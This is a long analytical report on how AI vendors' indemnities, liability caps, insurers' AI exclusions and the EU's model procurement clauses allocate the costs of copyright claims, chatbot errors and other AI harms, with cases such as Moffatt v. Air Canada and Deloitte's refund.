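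Even if the allegations against Delve are true, they don't prove that its clients' security was bad. Scape, a Delve customer, argues in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist whether or not anyone verified them properly. The case also doesn't show that most SOC 2 reports are unsound. Mondaq suspects that such practices are unusual but concedes that there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

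Customers might have suspected a problem from the price. By DeepDelver's account, Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 report from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and 200 hours of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) included. The $6,000 would have covered only $30 an hour for the testing, even if everything else had been free. DeepDelver says the customer got only an automated scan.

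DeepDelver's employer then used the report to sell to large companies, quite a few of which never opened it and just ticked a box. Others sent questionnaires, and Delve's software filled in about 70% of the answers from policies that DeepDelver says were untrue. The employer kept quiet about this until some buyers asked to see the results of the penetration test, which it didn't have. It lost several of those deals while it tried to do the missing work.

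## What do copyright indemnities cover?

An indemnity is a vendor's promise to pay if someone brings a certain kind of claim against the buyer. A buyer that relies on a worthless certificate, by contrast, usually has to bear the loss itself. AI vendors offer indemnities most readily for copyright claims. Developers train models on vast amounts of text, images and code, much of it under copyright, and a model can reproduce parts of this material. If a company publishes the reproduced material, the copyright owner could sue.

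### How the terms changed in 2023

In early 2023, customers usually carried this risk themselves. In April and May, Zuva, a legal software company, read the public terms of 13 products that offered or used generative AI, including its own. Nine sets of terms, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Stability AI, required the customer to indemnify the vendor and gave no indemnity in return. Only Cohere, Microsoft and Zuva promised customers any defence. Zuva suspected that large customers had negotiated better terms in private.

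By the end of the year, most big vendors had changed their position. InfoQ (2023) reported that Microsoft promised in September to defend commercial customers sued over its Copilot assistants or their output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. Google followed in October. By then, Adobe had made a similar promise to enterprise customers of its image generator, Firefly, according to TechYes' *Google copyright indemnification generative ai* (2023). OpenAI and AWS announced theirs in November, although Mondaq noted that OpenAI's published terms didn't yet contain all the details of its "Copyright Shield". Anthropic announced its own on 19 December. The law firm Proskauer, which also lists IBM and Shutterstock among the vendors offering such protection, said it had become standard over the year.

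Buyers' worries seem to be a large part of why vendors offered these indemnities. Google said its indemnity for training data wasn't new, but that customers wanted it spelled out. Microsoft cited customers' concerns when it extended its promise to the Azure OpenAI Service. Runtime's *AI vendors promised indemnification against lawsuits. The details are messy* points out that the vendors also had expensive new products to sell. Whatever their motives, vendors have responded much more to worries about copyright than to cities' questions about accuracy.

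### From lawsuit to payment

Suppose a bank pays $60,000 a year for an AI writing assistant and uses it to write a leaflet about mortgages. A magazine publisher sues the bank for $2 million, claiming that several paragraphs copy an article. The bank has to notify the vendor promptly and cooperate. The vendor then hires the lawyers, runs the case and pays the publisher if the bank loses or the parties settle.

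Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, let Anthropic choose the lawyers, the strategy and any settlement. The customer can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation, as long as the rejection is reasonable. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 also gives OpenAI sole control of the case, though customers may hire their own lawyers at their own expense.

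The vendor and the bank may want different things. The bank would probably want the case to end quickly and quietly. A vendor with hundreds of similar cases might keep fighting in the hope of a useful precedent, or settle generously to avoid a bad one.

Neither developer applies its liability cap to the copyright indemnity, so the indemnity should cover the full $2 million. For most other breaches, both limit what they owe to the previous 12 months' fees, which is $60,000 here. But the indemnity covers only what the publisher is owed, not the bank's pulped leaflets or the staff time that went into them.

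The bank could also lose the product. If OpenAI expects an infringement claim over a service, it can buy a licence, change the service, or end the contract and refund whatever the customer has prepaid. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, had a similar term for its coding assistant. Runtime pointed out that GitHub could settle a lawsuit for a customer and still leave the customer to rewrite a lot of code.

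In return, Anthropic's customers must indemnify it against claims about the material they put into the model and claims that arise from certain forbidden uses. This indemnity has no cap either. If the bank's staff had given the assistant articles they had no right to use, the bank might owe Anthropic far more than $60,000.

### Who qualifies

The indemnities are for paying business customers. Anthropic limits its indemnity to paid use. Google excludes free use and use paid for with credits, according to a clause in Law Insider's contract library, *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Products still being tested often don't qualify. OpenAI excludes its beta services, and Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a similar exclusion by Google. Microsoft's coverage was broader in 2023. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that its indemnity for Azure OpenAI included paid previews,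 according to a repost on AIPressRoom.

In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the indemnity for outputs applies to customers of its API (the connection through which other software uses its models) and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but the terms don't mention ChatGPT Business. Business customers may still have the general indemnity in the services agreement, but the May 2025 edition excludes claims arising from "Customer Content", which OpenAI's older *Business terms* used to mean both inputs and outputs. A small firm that buys the Business plan could easily assume that it is protected, but it would need to check the newer services agreement, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

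The indemnity also normally covers only the vendor's direct customer. Anthropic's covers the customer and its personnel but doesn't mention the customer's own clients. Montgomery County's chatbot runs on Azure OpenAI. If its supplier Zammo.ai holds the Azure account, Microsoft's indemnity covers Zammo.ai, and the county is protected only if its contract with Zammo.ai protects it.

### Training data and outputs

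A copyright owner can complain about how a developer trained a model or about what the model produced. The bank's case concerns an output. In a training claim, the owner would say the developer copied protected work to build the model, so anyone who uses the model benefits from the infringement. A customer can't prevent the copying and usually can't find out what the training data contained.

Google Cloud's indemnity, announced in 2023, promised to cover claims over both training data and outputs. Anthropic's definition also includes both. OpenAI's older business terms expressly mentioned training data, but its May 2025 agreement refers only to claims that "the Services infringe". That wording may well be broad enough to cover a training claim against a customer, but a cautious buyer would still ask OpenAI to restore the mention of training data.

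Indemnities may not cover outputs that result from data the customer supplies, such as company documents used to fine-tune a model (train it further). OpenAI doesn't cover an output if the customer had no right to use the documents that led to it, and Google has a similar exclusion. ConductAtlas records that AWS excludes outputs that result from infringing inputs.

### The filters customers must leave on

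Vendors make the promise conditional on the use of their safeguards. Microsoft gives the most detail. Its ready-made Copilots have fixed safeguards, so their users have nothing to set up. For companies that build their own products on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out several requirements:

- The product must include a standing instruction that tells the model not to infringe copyright.
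- The customer must test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report for Microsoft in case a claim arrives.
- A product that writes open-ended text must use a filter that blocks known protected text. For code, the filter can instead flag a match, as long as the customer then follows the licence it cites.
- A text or code product must also block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

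If someone sues, the customer has to prove it met all the requirements. Microsoft can add new requirements, generally with six months' notice. Customers can run the filter after the text has gone out, which is faster, but they lose protection for any text the filter flags.

OpenAI's condition is shorter and harder to apply. OpenAI withdraws cover if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or didn't use "any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". The bank would have to work out which features were relevant before anyone sued it.

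### Exclusions that catch ordinary use

Vendors won't pay for deliberate infringement, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse cover if the customer should have known that an output infringed someone's rights. A marketing assistant at the bank is unlikely to recognise a paragraph from a magazine she has never read. Kate Downing, a lawyer quoted by Runtime, said it would be impractical to have a lawyer review every output.

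A small difference in wording can determine whether an indemnity still applies after staff edit what the AI has written. Anthropic excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's changes. If a bank employee rewrote the leaflet's headline and left the disputed paragraphs alone, the bank should keep its cover. OpenAI's terms, without that limit, exclude outputs that the customer modified, transformed or combined with other companies' products. Read literally, they could end the bank's protection because of the new headline. Even pasting the text into another firm's layout software might count as a combination. An arbitrator might reject that reading, but the bank would have to argue the point with OpenAI while also wanting OpenAI to defend it against the copyright claim.

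GitHub's terms had a similar problem in late 2023. In the terms for its coding assistant, GitHub promised to cover suggested code, but its general terms covered only products that customers hadn't combined with anything else, and suggested code is meant to go into a larger program.

The indemnities mostly exclude trademark claims too. If a company uses a generated logo to sell shoes and another shoe company complains, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google won't cover the trademark claim. Anthropic also excludes claims that a customer used a patented invention contained in an output. Google stops covering an output if the customer keeps using it after the rights owner complains. That is a reasonable way to limit the damage, but the bank would have to withdraw its leaflet because of an allegation alone if it wanted to stay covered.

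### Models resold by a cloud provider, and open-weight models

Many companies get a developer's model through a separate cloud provider, whose indemnity may not cover it. The list of covered services that Google Cloud (2026) published in April includes five families of foundation models, all Google's own, so Anthropic's Claude isn't on it. Anthropic (2024) issued its own terms for customers who use Claude on Google's cloud, and those customers need to check those terms for protection.

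Amazon's list of covered services starts with its own Nova models, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the terms. In August 2026, Amazon added two AI agents and a product called Amazon Quick. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that other companies' models on Bedrock, Amazon's model platform, may be subject to the seller's own terms. Anthropic announced in December 2023 that it would soon protect customers who used Claude through Bedrock, as quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

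Microsoft's rules are the most complicated. A customer that connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, loses cover for that model's outputs unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the filter rules. In June 2026, Microsoft removed the sentence in its main licensing terms that named Copilot Studio as a covered product, and did not announce the change. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) explains that the cover continued because a separate web page still listed the product.

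Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A company that downloads such a model usually pays the developer nothing, so there is no paid service for an indemnity to cover. The developer also can't make users keep a filter on, which would make an indemnity riskier to offer. A vendor that builds a product on an open-weight model can offer its own indemnity, but the buyer then depends on the vendor being able to pay, and a $2 million claim could bankrupt a small vendor.

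The table compares six vendors and gives the date of the terms or announcement behind each row. Google has since replaced its April list.

| Vendor | What the promise covers | What a buyer should check | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outputs of Copilots, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio | Whether every required filter is on and the test report is on file | June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Training data and outputs, for paid use of listed services | Whether the model is one of Google's own | April 2026 |
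| OpenAI | Outputs of the API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Whether staff edit the outputs or combine them with other products | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Training data and outputs, for paid business use | Whether the contract is with Anthropic or a cloud provider | November 2026 |
| Amazon | Outputs of listed services, starting with its Nova models | Whether another company sells the model | August 2026 |
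| Adobe | Copyright, privacy and publicity claims by others against enterprise users of Firefly | Whether the current contract repeats the promise | October 2023 |

Adobe's indemnity is the only one in the table that expressly covers privacy and publicity claims, such as a complaint from someone whose face appears in a generated advertisement.

### What the promise costs the vendor

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a claim in any year, and each claim costs $2 million. The vendor should expect one claim a year, which works out to $200 per customer. If each customer pays $60,000 a year, the indemnity costs about 0.3% of revenue.

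Then a court rules against developers, and the chance of a claim rises to 1 in 100. The vendor now expects 100 claims a year, which would cost $200 million, a third of its revenue, or $20,000 per customer.

A run of unrelated claims is much less of a threat, since without such a ruling the vendor has only about an 8% chance of getting three or more claims in a year. But a ruling raises the risk for all its customers at once, so having many customers doesn't spread the risk. If the vendor thinks such a ruling has a 2% chance of applying in a given year, its expected cost for that year rises from about $2 million to about $6 million.

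The vendor can limit this exposure by withdrawing the indemnity. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects customers better, because OpenAI can't materially reduce the indemnity for outputs without their written consent. Amazon has already withdrawn a different indemnity. In February 2026 it told customers it would no longer protect them against patent claims over the audio and video formats in its media services, according to The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers*. Talks with patent holders over licence fees had failed. Vendors could withdraw copyright cover in the same way, at the time customers most need it.

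Zuva warned in 2023 that many similar claims could bankrupt a vendor and leave its customers to pay, and that the liability could far exceed the vendor's insurance.

### What the lawsuits have meant for customers

Copyright owners have mainly sued AI developers. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Runtime wrote that business customers were unlikely to be sued in the short term, because plaintiffs were concentrating on the big companies.

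The largest settlement followed that pattern. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The authors had sued Anthropic, not its customers, and the settlement didn't release claims about what Claude writes. Earlier in the case, the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The ruling gave customers some reassurance about training claims, although other judges needn't follow it, but it did little to help the bank because the bank's case is about an output.

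In November 2025, in a case closer to the bank's, a Munich court held that OpenAI, not the users who had typed simple prompts, was responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. A company that publishes an output in its own leaflet does more than type a prompt, so it shouldn't count on avoiding responsibility as those users did.

Runtime asked several vendors over a period of months how their indemnities work in practice, and none would explain on the record. Payouts could easily stay private, because a publisher may send a letter and accept a settlement without filing a lawsuit. OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from making public statements about the agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes with customers to arbitration. A buyer therefore can't judge from news reports how often vendors pay or how often they rely on an exclusion.

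### Confidence, money or safer training?

A vendor may offer an indemnity because it trained its model on properly licensed data and expects few claims. It may also expect to win in court, or be able to afford the losses. Only the first reason has much to do with the product.

The costs in the example suggest that a buyer can't tell these reasons apart. Suppose a careless vendor would face three times as many claims as a careful one, so the promise would cost it $600 per customer instead of $200. Each customer pays $60,000, so both vendors will offer it. Like an easy certificate in Spence's model, the promise costs too little to distinguish them. After the adverse ruling, it would cost the careful vendor $20,000 per customer and the careless vendor $60,000, its entire fee. The careless vendor would then probably stop offering it, and buyers could start to learn something from the promise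 about how each vendor had trained its model.

The events of 2023 are consistent with indemnities being cheap for vendors to offer. Vendors adopted them within months of one another, while the main legal questions were still open, and OpenAI and Microsoft kept theirs after The New York Times sued them. A buyer who got an indemnity from every bidder therefore learned very little about how the bidders differed, though this doesn't mean the vendors' training was careless.

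An indemnity could still lead a vendor to license more of its training data or build better filters, because preventing claims saves it money. Lawsuits against the vendor itself probably give it a much stronger reason to do both. Anthropic's settlement of one such lawsuit equals 750 years of indemnity claims at the example's original rate of $2 million a year. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well the filters work. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, told Runtime that vendors were "grading their own homework", though she thought they had probably done some checking before they promised to pay.

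The indemnities most clearly affect what customers do. A company that wants Microsoft's protection for a product built on Azure OpenAI has to test the product and keep its filters on, and an unconditional indemnity would give it no reason to do either. Most of this work concerns copied text and has no bearing on catastrophic risk. The jailbreak filter is an exception, since a trick that gets a model to recite a novel may also get it to explain something dangerous. A company that keeps the filter on to protect itself against publishers might therefore also block a few attempts to get dangerous information. But the filter works only in that company's product, and someone looking for help with a weapon could try another product that runs on the same model without it.

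## Who pays for harms other than copyright claims?

The buyer usually pays for other harms. A developer that promises to defend a buyer against a publisher's copyright claim may owe that buyer nothing under the same contract when the model gives a wrong answer. A disclaimer removes the promise that the product works well, so the buyer often has no breach to claim. A liability cap limits what the buyer can recover for any breach it does prove.

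### Wrong answers, bias, leaks and runaway agents

Anthropic sells its services and their outputs "as is" and doesn't promise that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first, and they must warn their own users to check factual claims. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This helps a buyer if a documented feature is missing, but probably not if an answer is wrong.

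Suppose the bank in the earlier copyright example, which pays $60,000 a year, puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot quotes too low a fee for repaying a mortgage early, and the bank honours the quote for 2,000 customers at a cost of $150 each, losing $300,000. Under either developer's terms, the bank could recover at most the previous 12 months' fees, or $60,000. If it pays monthly and the mistake comes after the first payment, the cap is $5,000. The bank would probably recover nothing, because the developer didn't promise that the answers would be right.

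Anthropic's cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent, as far as the law allows. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so a buyer would still have to prove something much worse than an ordinary mistake. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from the January 2026 edition of the agreement.

The terms are harsher on the customer when a model's decisions are biased. OpenAI forbids business customers to use its services in ways that break the law or violate other people's rights. An employer that unlawfully rejected applicants because of a model's ranking would therefore breach the terms. If the applicants sued OpenAI, the employer would have to indemnify OpenAI, and the liability cap doesn't apply to that indemnity. The employer can compare how often the model rejects men and women, but it can't see what in the training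 caused any difference.

If OpenAI leaks a customer's data in breach of its security or confidentiality duties, the customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes, but the cap still applies to the total. Anthropic's main terms exclude indirect losses even for these breaches. Buyers of business software sometimes negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches, known as a super-cap. Neither developer's main terms include one, though the data-protection addendum may. If the bank negotiated a super-cap of three times its fees and then lost $1 million in a leak, it would recover at most $180,000.

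Agents are riskier because they act before anyone has read an output. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold the customer responsible for activity under its account, so if a purchasing agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 50, the customer has to resolve the mistake with the furniture company. Anthropic's consumer terms are more explicit and make users promise that the actions they direct Claude to take won't break the law. OpenAI accepts "no liability" for beta services, so a company that tries an agent while OpenAI still classes it as beta can't claim even up to the cap.

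Developers have a reasonable argument for all this. They sell the same model to a student and to a bank, at similar prices, and only the bank knows how much depends on an answer. The argument is weaker for faults that the bank couldn't have found by checking.

A vendor between the developer and the buyer can offer the buyer better terms, but at its own risk. If the vendor's liability to a city is capped at $1 million, and the developer's liability is capped at the $30,000 the vendor pays it each year, the vendor may have to cover the other $970,000 itself.

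### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights, and the airline refused the discount.

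Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

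No supplier of the chatbot took part in the case, so the decision leaves open whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from one. It also leaves open whether a disclaimer to passengers would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt consulted it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though commentators often cite the case as an example of generative AI inventing a policy. The tribunal's reasoning would apply whether or not the chatbot used generative AI. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

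### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte's Australian firm for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to one of his colleagues. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, adds that the report cited imaginary research papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

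The department seems to have learned of the problem from outside. After a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI in its revised version and maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings.

Deloitte refunded its last instalment, which a department spokesperson quoted by CFO Dive put at a little over A$97,000. That is about 22% of the contract. A senator called for a full refund. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Its letterhead carries a notice that a statutory scheme limits its liability, but the two sides settled privately, so it's unclear whether the scheme affected the amount.

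In both cases, the organisation that passed the mistake on to its client paid for it, and the public accounts mention no contribution from an AI developer. The sums were small, and bad publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did.

### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

A buyer that can't recover a loss from its vendor may turn to its own insurer. Many ordinary policies covered AI losses because they didn't exclude them, which insurers call silent cover. The law firm Fenwick compares this with cyberattacks, which older policies covered silently until insurers added exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies.

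Much of the new wording comes from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001) writes standard policy language for American insurers. In January 2026 it released three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) summarises. The examples in the table are invented.

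| Form | Harms from generative AI that it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation | A shop's chatbot recommends a dangerous mix of cleaning products |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement falsely calls a competitor a fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work | A shelf falls because its AI-written assembly instructions were wrong |

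None of the three would make much difference to the bank's $300,000, since general liability policies mostly don't cover purely financial losses. Companies insure against those losses with errors and omissions policies. In 2025, the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for directors' liability policies. According to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, the exclusion's proposed wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that could exclude a claim over advice that an employee had only polished with a chatbot.

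It isn't clear how many insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know. AIG had asked for permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so yet. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the subject, because her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk.

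### Policies that come with a test

Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes several insurers that see the gap as a market. Armilla, a specialist, tests a client's AI model for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it. It also checks the client's risk management against international standards, and it turns down medical diagnosis and mental health products. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), covers both developers and users of AI. The broker Founder Shield adds AI malfunctions to professional policies and, for an extra charge, can extend the cover to mistakes such as ordering too much stock.

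Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would therefore lose money if its controls failed, which may not be true of AIUC.

Insurers ask for some of the same things as buyers. A vendor could probably use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to support both an application to Armilla and a bid for a city contract. But Armilla tests the model itself, while most of the cities in the FactSheet study had only the vendor's description. Insurers also need evidence of what happened when something goes wrong. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, an insurance newsletter, lists missing logs, prompts and version records among insurers' difficulties, because without these records nobody can work out which company in the chain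 caused a loss. The GovAI Coalition's form asks how the vendor monitors its system, but none of its 24 fields is about keeping such records for a dispute.

Insurers also have to know how many of their clients depend on the same model, which hardly matters to a single buyer. The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, compared with one for an employee's bad email. Few insurers publish their questions, so this comparison draws on a handful of companies, some of them start-ups with a product to promote. None of these accounts mentions testing whether a model will help with weapons.

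### Why a catastrophe has so little effect on the price

A company can't pay out more than it owns. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $2 million a year and the safeguard would save it $1 million a year. It wouldn't buy the safeguard even if the law made it fully liable.

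This problem shrinks as developers grow. With $500 billion in assets, the developer would save $25 million, so the safeguard would be worth buying. This holds only if victims can claim the full $500 billion, and the developer's customers can't. If 10,000 business customers each pay $60,000 a year, the cap limits their combined claims to $600 million, and halving a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying that is worth $30,000 a year.

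People who never signed the contract aren't bound by its liability cap, but they would have to prove that the developer was at fault and that its model caused the harm. Even then, OpenAI could pass part of the bill to a customer, because its agreement requires customers to indemnify it against claims related to applications they have built. A small software firm whose chatbot had helped a terrorist would be far less able to pay than OpenAI.

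Insurance can normally help a company cover losses it couldn't pay for alone, but one event can hit all of an insurer's clients at once, just as an adverse copyright ruling can for a vendor. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients that all use one model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs every client $1 million. The average cost is only $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. *The coverage gap* cites a Financial Times quote from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but couldn't price a failure in a widely used model that set off thousands of claims. A $1 trillion catastrophe would be 2,000 times as large as a $500 million loss.

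### Could insurers do for AI what they did for boilers?

*The coverage gap* argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government, and the idea has some historical support. In the nineteenth century, exploding steam boilers killed many people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. American fire insurers also backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment.

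Boilers suited this approach. They failed often enough for insurers to learn why, inspectors could find corrosion or faulty valves, and an explosion in one town didn't cause explosions in others. Owners could also repair a boiler or lower its pressure.

Everyday chatbot errors come fairly close. They are common, and a tester can count them. The buyer can limit what an agent can do, although it can't repair the underlying model. The main difference is that a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of clients on the same day. So insurers may well make AI products more reliable if they charge careful clients less instead of just excluding the risk.

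Insurance works much less well for catastrophic risk. Testers can check whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but insurers have no record of catastrophes to show how much a good test result lowers the risk. The damage could also exceed what insurers can pay, and a policy that covers only the first $500 million gives the insurer no financial reason to prevent losses above that amount.

Nuclear power shows that insurers can have a role even when disasters are rare and enormous. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and in return the law limits their total liability. Insurers inspect the plants. But this insurance is compulsory, whereas an AI developer that dislikes an insurer's tests can generally go without a policy.

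## What do European and British public buyers ask for?

A public buyer can write requirements for an AI system into the contract. These bind the vendor more firmly than answers to a questionnaire, and they can cover faults that indemnities and insurance policies leave out. Many public bodies lack the expertise to draft such terms, so the EU offers them a template. The British government relies more on disclosure. It suggests questions for bidders and requires its departments to publish records of the algorithms they use.

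### What the vendor promises under the EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for buying high-risk AI systems, which face the EU AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban. These include tools that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. A lighter set of clauses covers other systems that could still affect people's health, safety or rights, and a commentary explains how to use both sets. All three documents came out on 5 March 2025 and replaced a version from September 2023. In an earlier draft, the European Commission (2023) said the clauses were based on terms that Amsterdam developed in 2018 for buying algorithms.

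Public bodies can use, change or ignore the clauses. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains that they are not binding and that the Commission has not officially endorsed them, though it supported the group of public buyers that produced them. But once a contract includes the clauses, the vendor must follow them like any other term.

The high-risk version works roughly as follows:

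| Subject | What the vendor must do | What the buyer must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system before delivery | What the system is for |
| Data | Record where the data came from, check it for bias, and make sure it suits the people and place concerned | Who may use which datasets, and for what |
| Documentation | Hand over technical documents and instructions, and update them after substantial changes | Whether they must be in English |
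| Logs | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs until the contract ends | Whether it wants live access to them |
| Human oversight | Make sure staff can understand, overrule and stop the system | Whether to require particular measures |
| Accuracy and security | Reach an "appropriate level" of each | The level of accuracy and the security measures |
| Quality control | Keep written procedures, and check the system against the clauses before delivery | Nothing |
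| Audit | Answer questions, make staff available and open its premises | Whether to audit, and who does it |

The testing duty requires much more than most vendors described on their GovAI FactSheets. The vendor has to set its measures and pass marks before it tests, then give the buyer test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The buyer can also require a test in its own environment.

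However, the vendor itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out the check before delivery. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

The clauses also define the risks by the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The vendor of a benefits tool therefore has to consider whether officials will trust the tool's scores too readily, but has little reason to consider whether the underlying language model could help someone make a pathogen.

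The data clause works badly for vendors that build on another company's model. According to a drafting note, the clause assumes that the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to the data used in development. The note suggests other arrangements only where the public body alone holds the data. A small firm that sells a chatbot built on an OpenAI model can't check OpenAI's training data for bias, so it would have to negotiate the clause away or sign a promise it can't verify.

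Other clauses deal with problems that American cities had with their vendors. The vendor can use the public body's data only for the contract, unless an annex allows other uses. It also has to hand over the logs when the contract ends, so the buyer would have some of the records that insurers say are often missing after a failure.

The buyer can audit the vendor once a year and again after any substantial change to the system. The buyer chooses and pays the auditor, which avoids the conflict of interest behind most certificates. It can publish the conclusions and set a deadline for repairs, and a vendor that misses it is in default. But the buyer also has to pay the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach. A council that spends €60,000 a year on a tool is unlikely to spend another €40,000 on auditing it.

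The vendor must also indemnify the buyer against intellectual property or data protection claims that result from using the system. Unlike the developers' copyright indemnities, this one doesn't depend on the buyer keeping a filter on or leaving the output unedited. A vendor that signs it could therefore owe the buyer money that it can't recover from the developer.

The clauses leave all other liability to the main contract, along with payment, delivery dates and acceptance. If the main contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the cap could also limit what the vendor pays for breaking the clauses.

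### The light version

According to Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the light version of the clauses drops the quality management system, the vendor's formal check before delivery, the help with public registers and the buyer's right to audit. The vendor must still supply whatever information the buyer needs to judge compliance, so the buyer can ask for documents but has no right to inspect the vendor's premises or interview its staff.

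The light version is stricter in two respects. Its German translation, the European Commission's *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für KI ohne hohes Risiko* (2025), has standard terms that require the vendor to help the buyer assess the effect on fundamental rights and explain decisions to the people affected. Both duties are optional in the high-risk version.

Making these terms optional for high-risk systems seems backwards. The drafters may have thought high-risk systems didn't need them because the AI Act already requires many public bodies to assess how those systems affect people's rights and to explain decisions. But these legal duties fall on the body that uses the system, which will often need the vendor's help to meet them. A buyer that deletes the optional terms could have a legal duty but no contractual right to the information it needs to fulfil it.

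### The blank annexes

The law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, argues that the 2025 update did little more than tighten the references to the AI Act. His main example is the clause on accuracy and security, which he calls "an empty shell". It requires an appropriate level of accuracy but leaves the figure to Annex G, which contains only an instruction to the buyer to describe the required levels. The security annex is slightly more detailed, mentioning attacks such as tampering with training data or feeding the model misleading inputs, but it doesn't specify any defences.

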